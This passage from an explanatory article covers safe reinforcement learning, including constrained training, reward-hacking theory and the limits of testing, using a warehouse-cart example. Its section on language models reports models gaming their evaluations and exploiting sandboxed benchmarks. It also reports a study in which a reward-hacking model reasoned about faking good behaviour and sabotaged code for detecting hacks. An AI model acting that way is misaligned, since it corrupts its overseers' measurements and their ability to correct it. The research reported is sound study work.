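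If q is the probability of a fall and is no larger than α, the ledge route has the higher CVaR whenever C is below α/q − 10. For the plain average, the threshold was 1/q − 10. With α = 0.01 and q = 0.001, CVaR lowers the threshold from 990 to 0, so any positive penalty works. With q at one in a million, the threshold drops about a hundredfold, from 999,990 to 9,990. The designer must still choose C with some idea of how rare the accident is. CVaR is also still an average, though over fewer runs, and a high CVaR doesn't prove that no run contains a violation.

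### A limit in place of a penalty

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the safety requirement out of the reward and makes it a limit d on a separate average cost.

Suppose a fall gives the cart a reward of 0 and a cost of 1, and d is set at 0.0005 falls per run. If the cart takes the ledge on a share x of its runs, its expected reward is 9 + 0.99x and its expected cost is 0.001x. The best policy is again the half-and-half mixture, with an expected cost equal to d and an expected reward of 9.495.

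No value of C, and no other reward, makes this mixture the only optimum. Whatever values the designer assigns to the two routes, J is their weighted average, so its graph against x is a straight line. The line can rise, fall or stay level, but it cannot have its only peak at x = ½.

Skalse and Abate prove more generally that when an objective depends on several expected returns, a single reward can replace them only if the objective amounts to a weighted sum of those returns. Maximising one return while keeping another above a limit does not amount to a weighted sum, except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy already respects the limit.

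Many training methods for constrained problems nevertheless use a penalty internally. They combine the reward and the cost into one formula, called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (average cost of π − d).

The weight λ, which must not be negative, is a price per unit of cost. For a fixed λ, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise L, because it is just the expected return of a modified reward plus a constant. For the cart, λ plays the same role as C:

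| λ | Policy with the highest L | Highest L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always the ledge | 9.99 |
| 500 | Always the ledge | 9.74 |
| 990 | Every mixture | 9.495 |
| 2,000 | Always the floor | 10 |

The smallest number in the right-hand column is 9.495, exactly what the best policy within the limit earns. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that these two numbers are equal for constrained problems in general. The duality gap is the difference between them.

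The proof by Paternain and colleagues uses visit counts. For any weighted average of two policies' visit counts, there is a third policy with exactly those counts. Rewards and costs are sums over visit counts, so the third policy's reward and cost are averages in the same proportion. Relaxing the limit therefore brings steady or diminishing gains in reward, and this property closes the gap. The theorem requires bounded rewards and at least one policy that stays strictly within the limits. A gap remains for neural networks, but Paternain and colleagues argue that it can be made as small as one likes if the network is flexible enough.

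They concluded that one can solve the constrained problem by finding the right λ and then maximising L. Two years later, the same four researchers showed in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) that this does not always produce the right policy. Their example is an agent that moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and at a site it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site, and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. A simple solution is to toss a coin at every step, which splits the time equally between the three places.

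With fixed weights, the agent receives 1 point per step at the base, λ₁ at the first site and λ₂ at the second. If both weights are below 1, the best it can do is return to the base every other step. If the larger weight is above 1, the agent stays at that site forever. None of these policies reliably solves the task. If both weights equal 1, every place earns the same reward, so the correct policy ties with all the others.

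The zero duality gap still holds here, which guarantees that the right λ gives the right value of L. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the best constrained policies are always among those that maximise L at that λ. But other policies may also maximise L, including some that break the limit. For the cart, λ = 990 gives the right value, 9.495, but doesn't determine which policy the learner finds. A learner using that weight could choose the ledge and fall twice as often as the limit allows.

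### Finding the weight during training

Even when a fixed weight would work, finding it by hand can take many attempts. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated character that had to reach a goal in a video game. They imposed up to three requirements: look at a marker 90 per cent of the time, stay out of lava 99 per cent of the time, and keep some energy in reserve 99 per cent of the time. For each requirement they tried seven penalty weights, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward.

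With one requirement, the search took seven training runs, and many of the weights gave good results. With two, it took 49 runs, of which only two produced an agent that met both requirements and still navigated well. With three, none of the 343 runs succeeded. Each new requirement multiplies the number of runs by seven, and the share of usable combinations shrank as well. An expert might have guessed better weights, and a finer grid might have contained a solution.

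Lagrangian training adjusts the weight automatically. After each batch of experience, the algorithm compares the observed average cost with the limit:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (observed cost − d)),

where the step size η sets how fast the weight moves. If the agent exceeds the limit, the penalty rises. If it stays below, the penalty falls, which gives the agent more freedom to pursue the reward.

Suppose the cart starts with λ = 0, updates λ after every run with η = 1, and always takes whichever route currently scores higher. It begins on the ledge. Each fall adds about 1 to λ, and each run without a fall subtracts 0.0005 unless λ is already zero. So λ is roughly the number of falls beyond what the limit permits. The cart changes route only when λ reaches 990, which takes about two million runs. By then it has fallen about 2,000 times, twice as many falls as the limit permits for that many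 runs.

After that, the cart alternates between making about 1,000 runs beside the ledge, on average, before it falls, and taking the floor route for about 1,000 runs until λ drops below 990 again. Over a long period it averages five falls in 10,000 runs, as required. At any given moment, however, it is following either a policy with no risk or one with double the permitted risk, and it never settles on the half-and-half policy.

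Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observed the same switching in the monitoring problem and made it part of their method. They treat λ as part of the state, train the agent to act well for every value of it, and keep updating λ while the agent is in use. They prove that the long-run averages meet the limits with probability one, and that the expected reward comes within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B bounds how far a single step's cost or reward can be from its limit. In a harder version of the problem, the agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four different regions. All 100 test runs, each 200,000 steps long, met these requirements by the end.

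Stopping the updates would remove the guarantee, because the policy at that point may break a limit. One could instead mix all the policies produced during training, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider it impractical to store them all when each has many parameters.

More common methods update the policy gradually alongside λ, which makes the swings larger. In one simulation, the weight for the first site rose above 1 after about 382,000 short runs, but the agent had to relearn what to do and kept neglecting the site until about run 390,000.

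Roy and colleagues report better results from setting the weights automatically than from their grid search, but they had to modify the standard method. When they imposed five requirements at once, an agent trained with the standard method satisfied all of them but failed to navigate. It had learned trivial behaviour, and it could not improve at the main task without temporarily breaking a requirement. They then added a requirement that the agent reach its goal in 99 per cent of runs, and it learned to navigate while satisfying the other five.

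They also trained an agent with a requirement it could not meet, which was never to touch the ground. The penalty weight for that requirement grew until learning collapsed. Rescaling the weights so that they always added up to 1 prevented this.

### What an average-cost limit leaves open

If training succeeds, an average-cost limit gives the designer direct control over how often a hazard occurs, which no fixed penalty did in the cart's case. But the hazard can still happen within the limit. A cart that takes each route half the time meets its limit of 0.0005 falls per run, yet it has less than a 1 per cent chance of completing 10,000 runs without a fall.

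Setting the limit to zero does not fully solve this. The theorems of Paternain and Calvo-Fullana and their colleagues both assume that some policy stays strictly inside the limit, and no policy can have fewer than zero falls, so neither theorem covers this case. The update rule still works for the cart, because λ can now only rise, and once it exceeds 990 the cart always takes the floor. Reaching that value takes about 990 falls with η = 1. With η = 1,000 a single fall is enough, but the cart still has to fall that once.

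A designer could instead start λ above 990, and the cart would never try the ledge. But the designer would have to know roughly where the threshold lies, and the automatic adjustment was meant to make that unnecessary.

Violations during training may be harmless in a simulator. Roy and colleagues accept them deliberately, because their agents had to pass through policies that broke the rules to reach good policies that followed them. For a physical robot that learns on the job, the same process would cause real accidents. The method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also allows some violations after deployment, because the limit holds only for long-run averages and the agent may exceed it for a time whenever λ is too low.

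The designer must also define the cost correctly. Roy and colleagues warn that an arbitrary cost function can lead to unforeseen behaviour, much as a badly chosen reward can. They therefore recommend costs that record only whether an event happened, so that the limit has a plain meaning, such as "in lava at most 1 per cent of the time". Even then, the limit covers only the events that the system detects. If the warehouse's sensor registers a fall only when the cart lands upside down, the limit does not apply to other falls.

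## What goes wrong when the reward differs from what the designer wants?

A sensor that misses falls undermines the reward as well as the cost limit. Suppose the designer considers a fall as bad as losing 2,000 points. The ledge route is then worth 9.99 − 2 = 7.99, so the floor route, at 9, is better. But the cart always lands on its wheels, so the sensor detects no falls, and each one earns 0 instead of −2,000. The ledge route therefore scores 9.99 in training, and the optimal cart takes it on every run. A larger penalty would not change this, because the cart never receives it.

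The agent trains on the proxy reward. The true reward would express what the designer wants, so here it would account for the falls that the sensor misses. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward while doing worse by the true reward. Skalse and colleagues cite a boat in a racing game that circled to collect power-ups instead of following the track, and a robot that placed itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp.

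### Hackable and unhackable rewards

How close must a proxy be to the true reward before it is safe to optimise? Skalse and colleagues start from a strict definition. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from π to π′ is then an improvement under one reward and a change for the worse under the other. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable. Ties do not count as disagreement, so two policies can have equal value under an unhackable proxy but different values under the true reward.

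Their example is a household robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean and receives a fixed reward for each one it cleans. The table lists the rewards in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen.

| True reward | Proxy reward | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | The missing kitchen can never outweigh a room that the proxy counts |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy prefers the attic alone (1 against 0) to the other two rooms, which are truly worth 2 |
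| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are truly worth more than any single room |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The proxy prefers attic and bedroom (2 against 1) to the kitchen, but they are truly worth 2.5 against 3 |

A designer can safely leave details out of the reward function as long as together they matter less than any single detail left in. The last two rows differ only in the true value of the kitchen, which a designer might easily misjudge.

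### Why nearly every proxy is hackable

Even the proxy in the first row fails if the robot may act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, one day in ten, averages 0.1 under both rewards. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, every day, scores 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks it below the robot that cleans less often.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same J. Their main theorem is that if a set of policies contains an open set, any two non-trivial, unhackable rewards must rank its policies in exactly the same order. A set is open if slightly changing any of its policies' action probabilities, in any direction, gives another policy in the set. The set of all policies contains an open set, so a non-trivial, unhackable proxy for it would have to reproduce the true reward's whole ranking.

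The proof rests on the formula for J as a sum of rewards multiplied by visit counts. If a small change of policy alters the visit counts by ΔF, then J changes by

ΔJ = Σ R(s, a) · ΔF(s, a).

Within an open set, ΔF can point in any direction the environment permits. For each reward, a flat boundary splits these directions in half, with those that raise J on one side and those that lower it on the other. If the two rewards have different boundaries, some directions between them raise the proxy and lower the true reward. To rule out such directions, the boundaries must coincide and both rewards must rise on the same side. Because J is linear in the visit counts, the two rewards then agree everywhere on which changes are improvements.

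The robot takes a step inside the wedge if it cleans the attic 10 percentage points more often and the kitchen 50 points less often. This raises the proxy by 0.1 and lowers the true reward by 0.4. The true reward (1, 1, 1) and the proxy (1, 1, 0) are about 35 degrees apart, so if the robot changed its three probabilities in a random direction, about one in five of the changes that raised the proxy would lower the true reward.

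The theorem still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only nearly deterministic policies, since both sets contain open sets. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem by comparing slopes. Either some small change of policy raises one J and lowers the other, or the two always rise together, so they rank policies identically. This version also covers agents that plan with a mistaken world model.

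Both proofs assume finitely many states and actions. They may also not apply to a neural network with fewer parameters than the environment has states. Such a network cannot change every action probability independently, so its set of policies contains no open set. Skalse and colleagues give two examples of infinite policy sets that contain no open set, and only one of them has an interesting unhackable pair.

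### A short list of policies

Skalse and colleagues prove, however, that if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, every true reward has a non-trivial unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently. A designer can find one by gradually changing the true reward until it is about to reverse the order of two policies. At that point the two are tied, so the new reward differs from the true one without reversing the order of any pair.

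*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original theorem: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one straight line. The delivery cart shows why with three policies: always taking the floor, always taking the ledge, and taking each on half the runs. J changes linearly with the share of ledge runs, so a reward that ties two of the policies ties all three and is trivial. Every other reward ranks the policies either in the same order as the true reward or in reverse.

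The finite result has limited practical use because the construction starts from the true reward, and a designer who knew the true reward would not need a proxy.

### What the theorem does not show

The theorem guarantees that a bad pair of policies exists, but training need not move from the better one to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". A reversal also counts no matter how small the loss of true reward is or which way the rewards disagree. In theory, a dishwashing robot could solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, earning a low proxy reward and a high true reward. The dishwashing reward is therefore hackable, although this possibility is no reason to worry about the robot.

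Experiments are needed to show whether training does find the bad policies. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues, who built proxy rewards for several environments and found that optimising these rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. The theorem makes these failures less surprising, but no one could have used it to predict which five settings would have them.

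Unhackability would not be enough for safety either, since the ranking that it preserves is still by average reward.

### A more practical definition

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the strict definition too demanding to describe the proxies that people use. Designers choose a proxy, they argue, because it tracks the true reward in the behaviour they have in mind. They call this behaviour the base policy. It might be typical human driving, or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward then counts as a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits:

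r = E[(proxy − its mean) × (true − its mean)] / (σ_proxy × σ_true),

where σ is a standard deviation and all averages are taken under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate well when every car drives as a human would. But the policy that optimised average speed used its cars to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

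The remedy is to penalise the agent for straying from the base policy. For any policy π that visits only states and actions the base policy also visits, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)],

where both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations. The quantity χ² measures how far the visit counts have moved. If π spends all its time in situations that made up half of the base policy's visits, χ² is 1. If they made up only 1 per cent, it is 99. With r = 0.9, the proxy must rise by more than 0.44 standard deviations in the first case, and by more than 4.3 in the second, before the formula guarantees any true gain.

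The cart example shows that a high correlation alone does not make a proxy safe to train on. Suppose the base policy takes the ledge once in 100,000 runs, and delivery values, which both rewards record correctly, have a standard deviation of 1. With one reward counted per run, the proxy that misses every fall has a correlation of about 0.98 with the true reward, because falls are so rare under the base policy. But training on this proxy makes the cart take the ledge every time, which lowers its true reward from 9 to 7.99. The risk is visible in the formula, where χ² is about 100,000, so the guarantee is only that the true reward has not dropped by more than about 60 standard deviations.

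Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with traffic and glucose values in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
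| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tried |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every environment, training on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy, and training with the penalty did better than it. The penalty in the table is on changes in both the agent's actions and the states it reaches. In the insulin task, a penalty on changes in actions alone did not beat the base policy, because slightly smaller doses, repeated over time, took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. These figures use the penalty strength that did best on the true reward in each environment, and a designer would not be able to measure that reward.

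The weaker definition at least makes it possible to prove that a reward is not hackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does this by proving that the best policy for its repaired reward earns at least as much true reward as the base policy. But a policy that drives better than humans on average can still cause a kind of crash that human drivers never cause.

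### Training against the worst plausible reward

A designer who knows only that the proxy correlates with the true reward could prepare for the worst case. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward whose correlation with the proxy is r, and train the policy that does best under the least favourable of them. With all rewards rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, this amounts to maximising

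r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²),

where P is the new policy's average proxy reward. If the true reward is among those considered, its gain over the base policy is at least this large.

In the same five environments, policies trained this way had better worst-case returns than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty. Part of the difference arose because the earlier method measured χ² with a second neural network that had received too little training, so some policies still entered situations that the base policy never reached. Training that network for longer reduced the problem.

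The guarantee holds only if the policy stays in situations the base policy has visited. In other situations, the correlation doesn't limit the reward, so the worst plausible reward is arbitrarily bad. When Liu and colleagues measured worst-case returns, they left out runs that entered such situations and reported separately how often these occurred. This is reasonable because the return would otherwise be undefined, but an unforeseen disaster would occur in the excluded runs. The designer must also choose r without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and chose ones ranging from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin, and they acknowledge that no principled method exists.

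### Does finite evaluation make hacking inevitable?

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) argue that reward hacking follows from the limits of any evaluation. They adapt a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure.

Their basic model assumes that quality has several dimensions, the evaluation covers only some of them, the agent responds to the evaluation, and the agent's effort is limited. The agent behaves as if it gave each dimension a weight. For a measured dimension, the weight is λr + (1 − λ)w, where w is the designer's weight, r is the evaluation's weight, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation rather than the designer's own goal drives the agent. For an unmeasured dimension, the weight is only (1 − λ)w. Unmeasured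 dimensions therefore lose the most weight relative to what the designer wants, and the agent puts too little effort into them.

For example, suppose the designer values speed and careful handling equally, but the evaluation measures only speed. Let w and r be 1, let λ be ½, and let quality grow with the square root of effort. The agent's weights are then 1 for speed and ½ for care, so it devotes 80 per cent of its effort to speed. Total quality is about 5 per cent lower than with the even split the designer would have preferred.

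Wang and Huang's second assumption is doubtful in the form their proof needs, though they consider all their assumptions undeniable. Their model assumes that the evaluation gives some dimensions no weight, which does not follow from its output being limited to a few numbers, or even to one. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a single score can rank outcomes perfectly for a particular task. Wang and Huang reply that one score can steer the agent in only one direction and leaves all the others uncontrolled. But they also define the designer's goal as a single weighted sum. If the score equals that sum, the designer neither gains nor loses from changes in the uncontrolled directions. The argument therefore also needs the premise that real evaluations omit things that matter, which is a plausible but empirical claim.

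The same caution applies to their result about tools. They assume that each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools create at least 5,050. An evaluator who runs five checks per tool can cover up to 91 per cent of the dimensions with 10 tools, but only about 10 per cent with 100. However, this count doesn't weight dimensions by importance, so if most interactions hardly matter, coverage can fall sharply while the loss stays small.

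"Hacking" here also means only falling short of the best allocation of effort, as the agent in the example does while achieving 95 per cent of the possible quality. Wang and Huang report no experiments, but they suggest giving the same model more tools and measuring whether it gets worse at whatever the evaluation ignores.

### Measurements in language models

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of proxy that developers use to train language models. The first is a reward model that predicts which answers human raters would prefer, but raters may prefer a confident tone. The second is ratings from another AI model, which pass on that model's biases. The third is an automatic check of the final answer, which ignores how the model arrived at it.

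How often a model hacks its score varies widely with the task. In June 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had hacked its score in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks, about 30 per cent. On a larger and more varied set of software tasks, the model did so in 8 of 1,087 runs, under 1 per cent. One difference was that the model could often see the scoring code in the research tasks.

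*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that frontier coding models rarely tried to obtain the answer to an easy problem instead of working it out, but that more of the models tried this on harder problems. Some recognised that they were in a sandboxed benchmark and exploited it anyway. A low rate of such attempts on routine work may therefore not hold for the difficult tasks that people most want to delegate.

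Hacks are hard to count reliably because someone has to decide afterwards whether an odd solution was a cheat. Two benchmarks from August 2026 plant opportunities to cheat in advance. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) collected 2,225 runs on 89 command-line tasks, each with an added loophole whose use software can detect. *BAITBENCH* (2026) asks seven agents to improve a machine-learning program's score on a test set whose answers they can reach but are told to use only through the official scorer. Planted loopholes make the count more objective, but they measure what an agent does when a shortcut is available, not how often shortcuts arise in ordinary work.

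A model that learns to hack its reward can also start to misbehave in other tasks. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about possible hacks, then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's own training where those hacks worked. As the model learned to hack, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing coding checks. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about faking good behaviour. When they asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of runs.

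After further training on ordinary conversations, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable was simpler and worked better. The model still hacked, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The researchers had deliberately taught the model about hacks and chosen vulnerable environments, so the study shows that hacking can lead to wider misbehaviour but doesn't measure how often this happens.

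### Would better rewards solve the problem?

Better reward models help, but the experiments give little sign that they ever become safe to optimise without limit. In the chatbot experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues trained on a small reward model and treated a larger one as the true reward. They did not train on the larger model because they had found that a policy could hack it too, given enough optimisation. Liu and colleagues tried combining several reward models, but the result improved only slightly on the base policy.

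A model can also satisfy a judge without any training. Wahi describes how revising a model's written instructions raised the share of its explanations that passed an AI judge from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The new instructions used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects, which was its task.

Automatic checks, usually called verifiable rewards, look more promising. A program compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests, so a persuasive style does not increase the reward. But code can pass every test and still fail on other inputs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses what happens when a checker accepts all correct answers and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers that the checker accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Since every correct answer is accepted,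 the share of answers that are correct is p(1 − q). Training raises p, but q can rise too. If p rises from 60 to 70 per cent and q from 30 to 50 per cent, the reward increases while the share of correct answers falls from 42 to 35 per cent.

The outcome depends partly on how many accepted answers are wrong when training starts, because wrong answers that pass the check receive the same reward as correct ones. In a simple simulated task, Moya and colleagues found that correctness improved throughout training when 10 per cent of accepted answers were wrong at the start. At 30 per cent it rose and then fell, and at 50 per cent it fell from the beginning. So an imperfect check can be good enough if the model rarely exploits it at the start.

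Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone is not enough to determine which case applies. A checker may accept the same answers in two tasks, even though all of those answers are correct in one task and some are wrong in the other. The rewards are then identical, so training proceeds identically, and no monitor that sees only the record can tell the two tasks apart. For the same reason, no adjustment based on the record alone can guarantee fewer wrong answers without risking the correct ones. The proof does not rule out learning more from another source, such as a person who reads the answers.

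The researchers tested such a source on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that was right in those two places and wrong elsewhere. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. When they also audited every accepted answer for correctness and used the results to correct the training, 97.2 per cent were correct. When they audited only a random quarter of accepted answers, 95.2 per cent were correct.

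The researchers had made hacking easy by including examples of it in the model's initial training. Hacking was also easy to catch in this setup, because the model used one trick, copying the hint, so often that a random quarter of the answers contained plenty of examples. The researchers' theorem assumes that the audits cover every wrong answer the model might give that the checker would accept. But a trick that appears once in 100,000 answers would probably escape an audit of a few thousand.

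## Can every situation be tested, or the policy proved safe?

An audit of a few thousand answers can miss a rare trick because it covers only a sample. Testing an agent in every situation it could meet would remove that problem, but most tasks involve far too many situations to test them all.

### Counting the situations

Suppose ten quantities describe the delivery cart's situation: its position along and across the aisle, its speed and heading, the weight of its load, its battery charge, the slipperiness of the floor, and the distance, direction and speed of the nearest person. If each can take ten values, there are 10¹⁰, or ten billion, situations. A simulator that tests a thousand per second would take 116 days to test them all, which is slow but possible.

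However, the cart makes many decisions in a row, and its surroundings can change after each one. If ten different things can happen at every step, a run of 20 steps can unfold in 10²⁰ ways from each of the 10¹⁰ starting situations, or 10³⁰ ways in total. Simulating them all at a million runs per second would take more than two million times the age of the universe.

If the Markov assumption holds, how the cart reached a state does not matter. A program called a model checker can then visit each of the ten billion states once, note which states can follow it, and search for a path to a bad one. This requires a complete description of how the environment responds, and each additional variable with ten values multiplies the number of states by ten.

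The ten values are a simplification, because speed and distance vary continuously and no list can contain every value. Testing a grid of evenly spaced values leaves gaps, and a neural network's choice of action can change abruptly within a gap. Suppose the cart fails only when each of the ten quantities lies within a particular 1 per cent of its range. A grid of ten values per quantity has about one chance in ten billion of including a failure. To be certain of including one, the grid needs 100 values per quantity, or 10²⁰ tests. The designer would also have to know the size of the dangerous region to choose that spacing.

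A digital camera can produce only a finite number of images, but there are far too many to test them all. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of different images has about 362,500 digits.

### What a clean test record shows

Testers therefore have to sample. In random testing, they draw situations from the expected conditions of use and count the failures. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, one run passes with probability 1 − p and n runs all pass with probability

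(1 − p)ⁿ.

For the ledge route, p is 0.001. The number of runs at which this probability drops to 5 per cent is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2.

If a policy completes 2,995 test runs without a fall, testers can exclude a failure probability of 0.001 or more per run at 95 per cent confidence. A policy at least that dangerous would have less than a one in 20 chance of completing all those runs without a fall. The 95 per cent is not the probability that the policy is safe, which also depends on what the testers had reason to believe before the test.

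Ruling out a failure probability of p or higher with 95% confidence takes about 3/p runs without a failure, or three million if p is one in a million. A single failure during the test raises the number of runs needed. For p = 0.001, it rises from 2,995 to about 4,740.

Random testing can put an upper bound on the probability of a violation. A warehouse that makes 100 deliveries a day would need only a month without a fall to show that its cart falls less than once in 1,000 runs. But no number of clean runs shows that the cart never falls, because a small enough probability of falling is always consistent with the results.

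A shorter test can favour the wrong policy. If the designer repairs the cart's sensor and sets the penalty at C = 2,000, the true average is 7.99 for the ledge route and 9 for the floor route. As in training, a batch of 100 ledge runs usually contains no fall. This happens 90.5 per cent of the time, and the average is then exactly 10, so the ledge looks better than the floor. In the other 9.5 per cent of tests, the average is −10.1 or lower, so no test of 100 runs can give an average close to 7.99.

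Longer tests bring the average reward closer to its true value, but slowly. The reward of a single ledge run has a standard deviation of about 63.5 points, so the typical error of an average over n runs is about 63.5/√n. The designer needs about 16,000 runs to shrink this error to half the gap between 7.99 and 9. If falls were ten times rarer and the penalty for falling were ten times larger, the gap would be nearly the same, but the test would need about 160,000 runs.

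Trained neural networks show the same pattern. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks and examined the five best. In the simpler task, where an agent crosses a flat area while avoiding obstacles, these five succeeded in 91 to 97 per cent of runs, and none collided in 100 random trials. But a program that analyses the network itself found inputs that would make each of the five act unsafely.

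In another evaluation, the same five policies had collision rates between 0.21 and 0.62 per cent. If those are shares of runs, the clean trials were unremarkable, because a policy would have an 81 per cent chance of completing 100 trials without a collision at the lowest rate and a 54 per cent chance at the highest.

A clean test record is even less informative when the policy was picked as the best of many candidates. If 250 policies each had a 1 per cent chance of failing any given run, about 91 would complete 100 runs without failing.

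*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder task, in which a robot had to find its way through unknown surroundings with a laser range finder. After training, it reached its target in 98.1 per cent of runs and collided in 1.2 per cent. A robot with that collision rate would still complete 100 trials without a collision about 30 per cent of the time. Failures can be much rarer. Uesato and colleagues found that a simulated humanoid failed once in 110,000 runs, and at that rate it would complete a test of 2,995 runs without failing 97 per cent of the time.

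### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this problem long before deep reinforcement learning. For an airliner's most critical functions, regulators expect at most about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that tests cannot establish such a rate. By the formula above, demonstrating it would take about three billion failure-free hours, which is some 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand.

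Running several independently written programs side by side doesn't avoid the difficulty. Two moderately reliable programs would rarely fail together if their failures were independent, but different programmers may make the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli pointed out that showing the failures to be independent would take as much testing as the original problem did.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what a tester with no initial opinion about the failure rate should expect after t hours without a failure. If the tester starts by treating all rates as equally plausible, the probability of s more hours without a failure is

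t / (t + s).

After a year without a failure, the chance of another such year is only one half. For that chance to be 99.9 per cent, a tester needs a record of 999 years without a failure.

The best-known application to learning systems is Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study that calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. It compared the cars with American drivers in 2013, who had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The times in brackets are for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

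| What the test must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, from miles without any such event | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The cars' own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
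| A rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The first row uses the same formula as the cart's 2,995 runs. The number in the second row is much larger because measuring a rate requires failures to count. Estimating a rate to within 20 per cent takes about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 failures, however rare they are. A fleet would kill about 96 people before its death rate could be measured this precisely. The cart would have to fall about 96 times, which would take some 96,000 runs by the ledge.

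Small improvements are the hardest to confirm. If self-driving cars' death rate were only 5 per cent lower than human drivers', confirming the difference would take 215 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show whether the cars are safer before they go on sale, and that some uncertainty would remain even with other methods.

### Can prior knowledge shorten the test?

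The RAND calculation uses only the test miles, but engineers usually know something about a car before it goes on the road. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) shows how to include that knowledge without overstating its strength.

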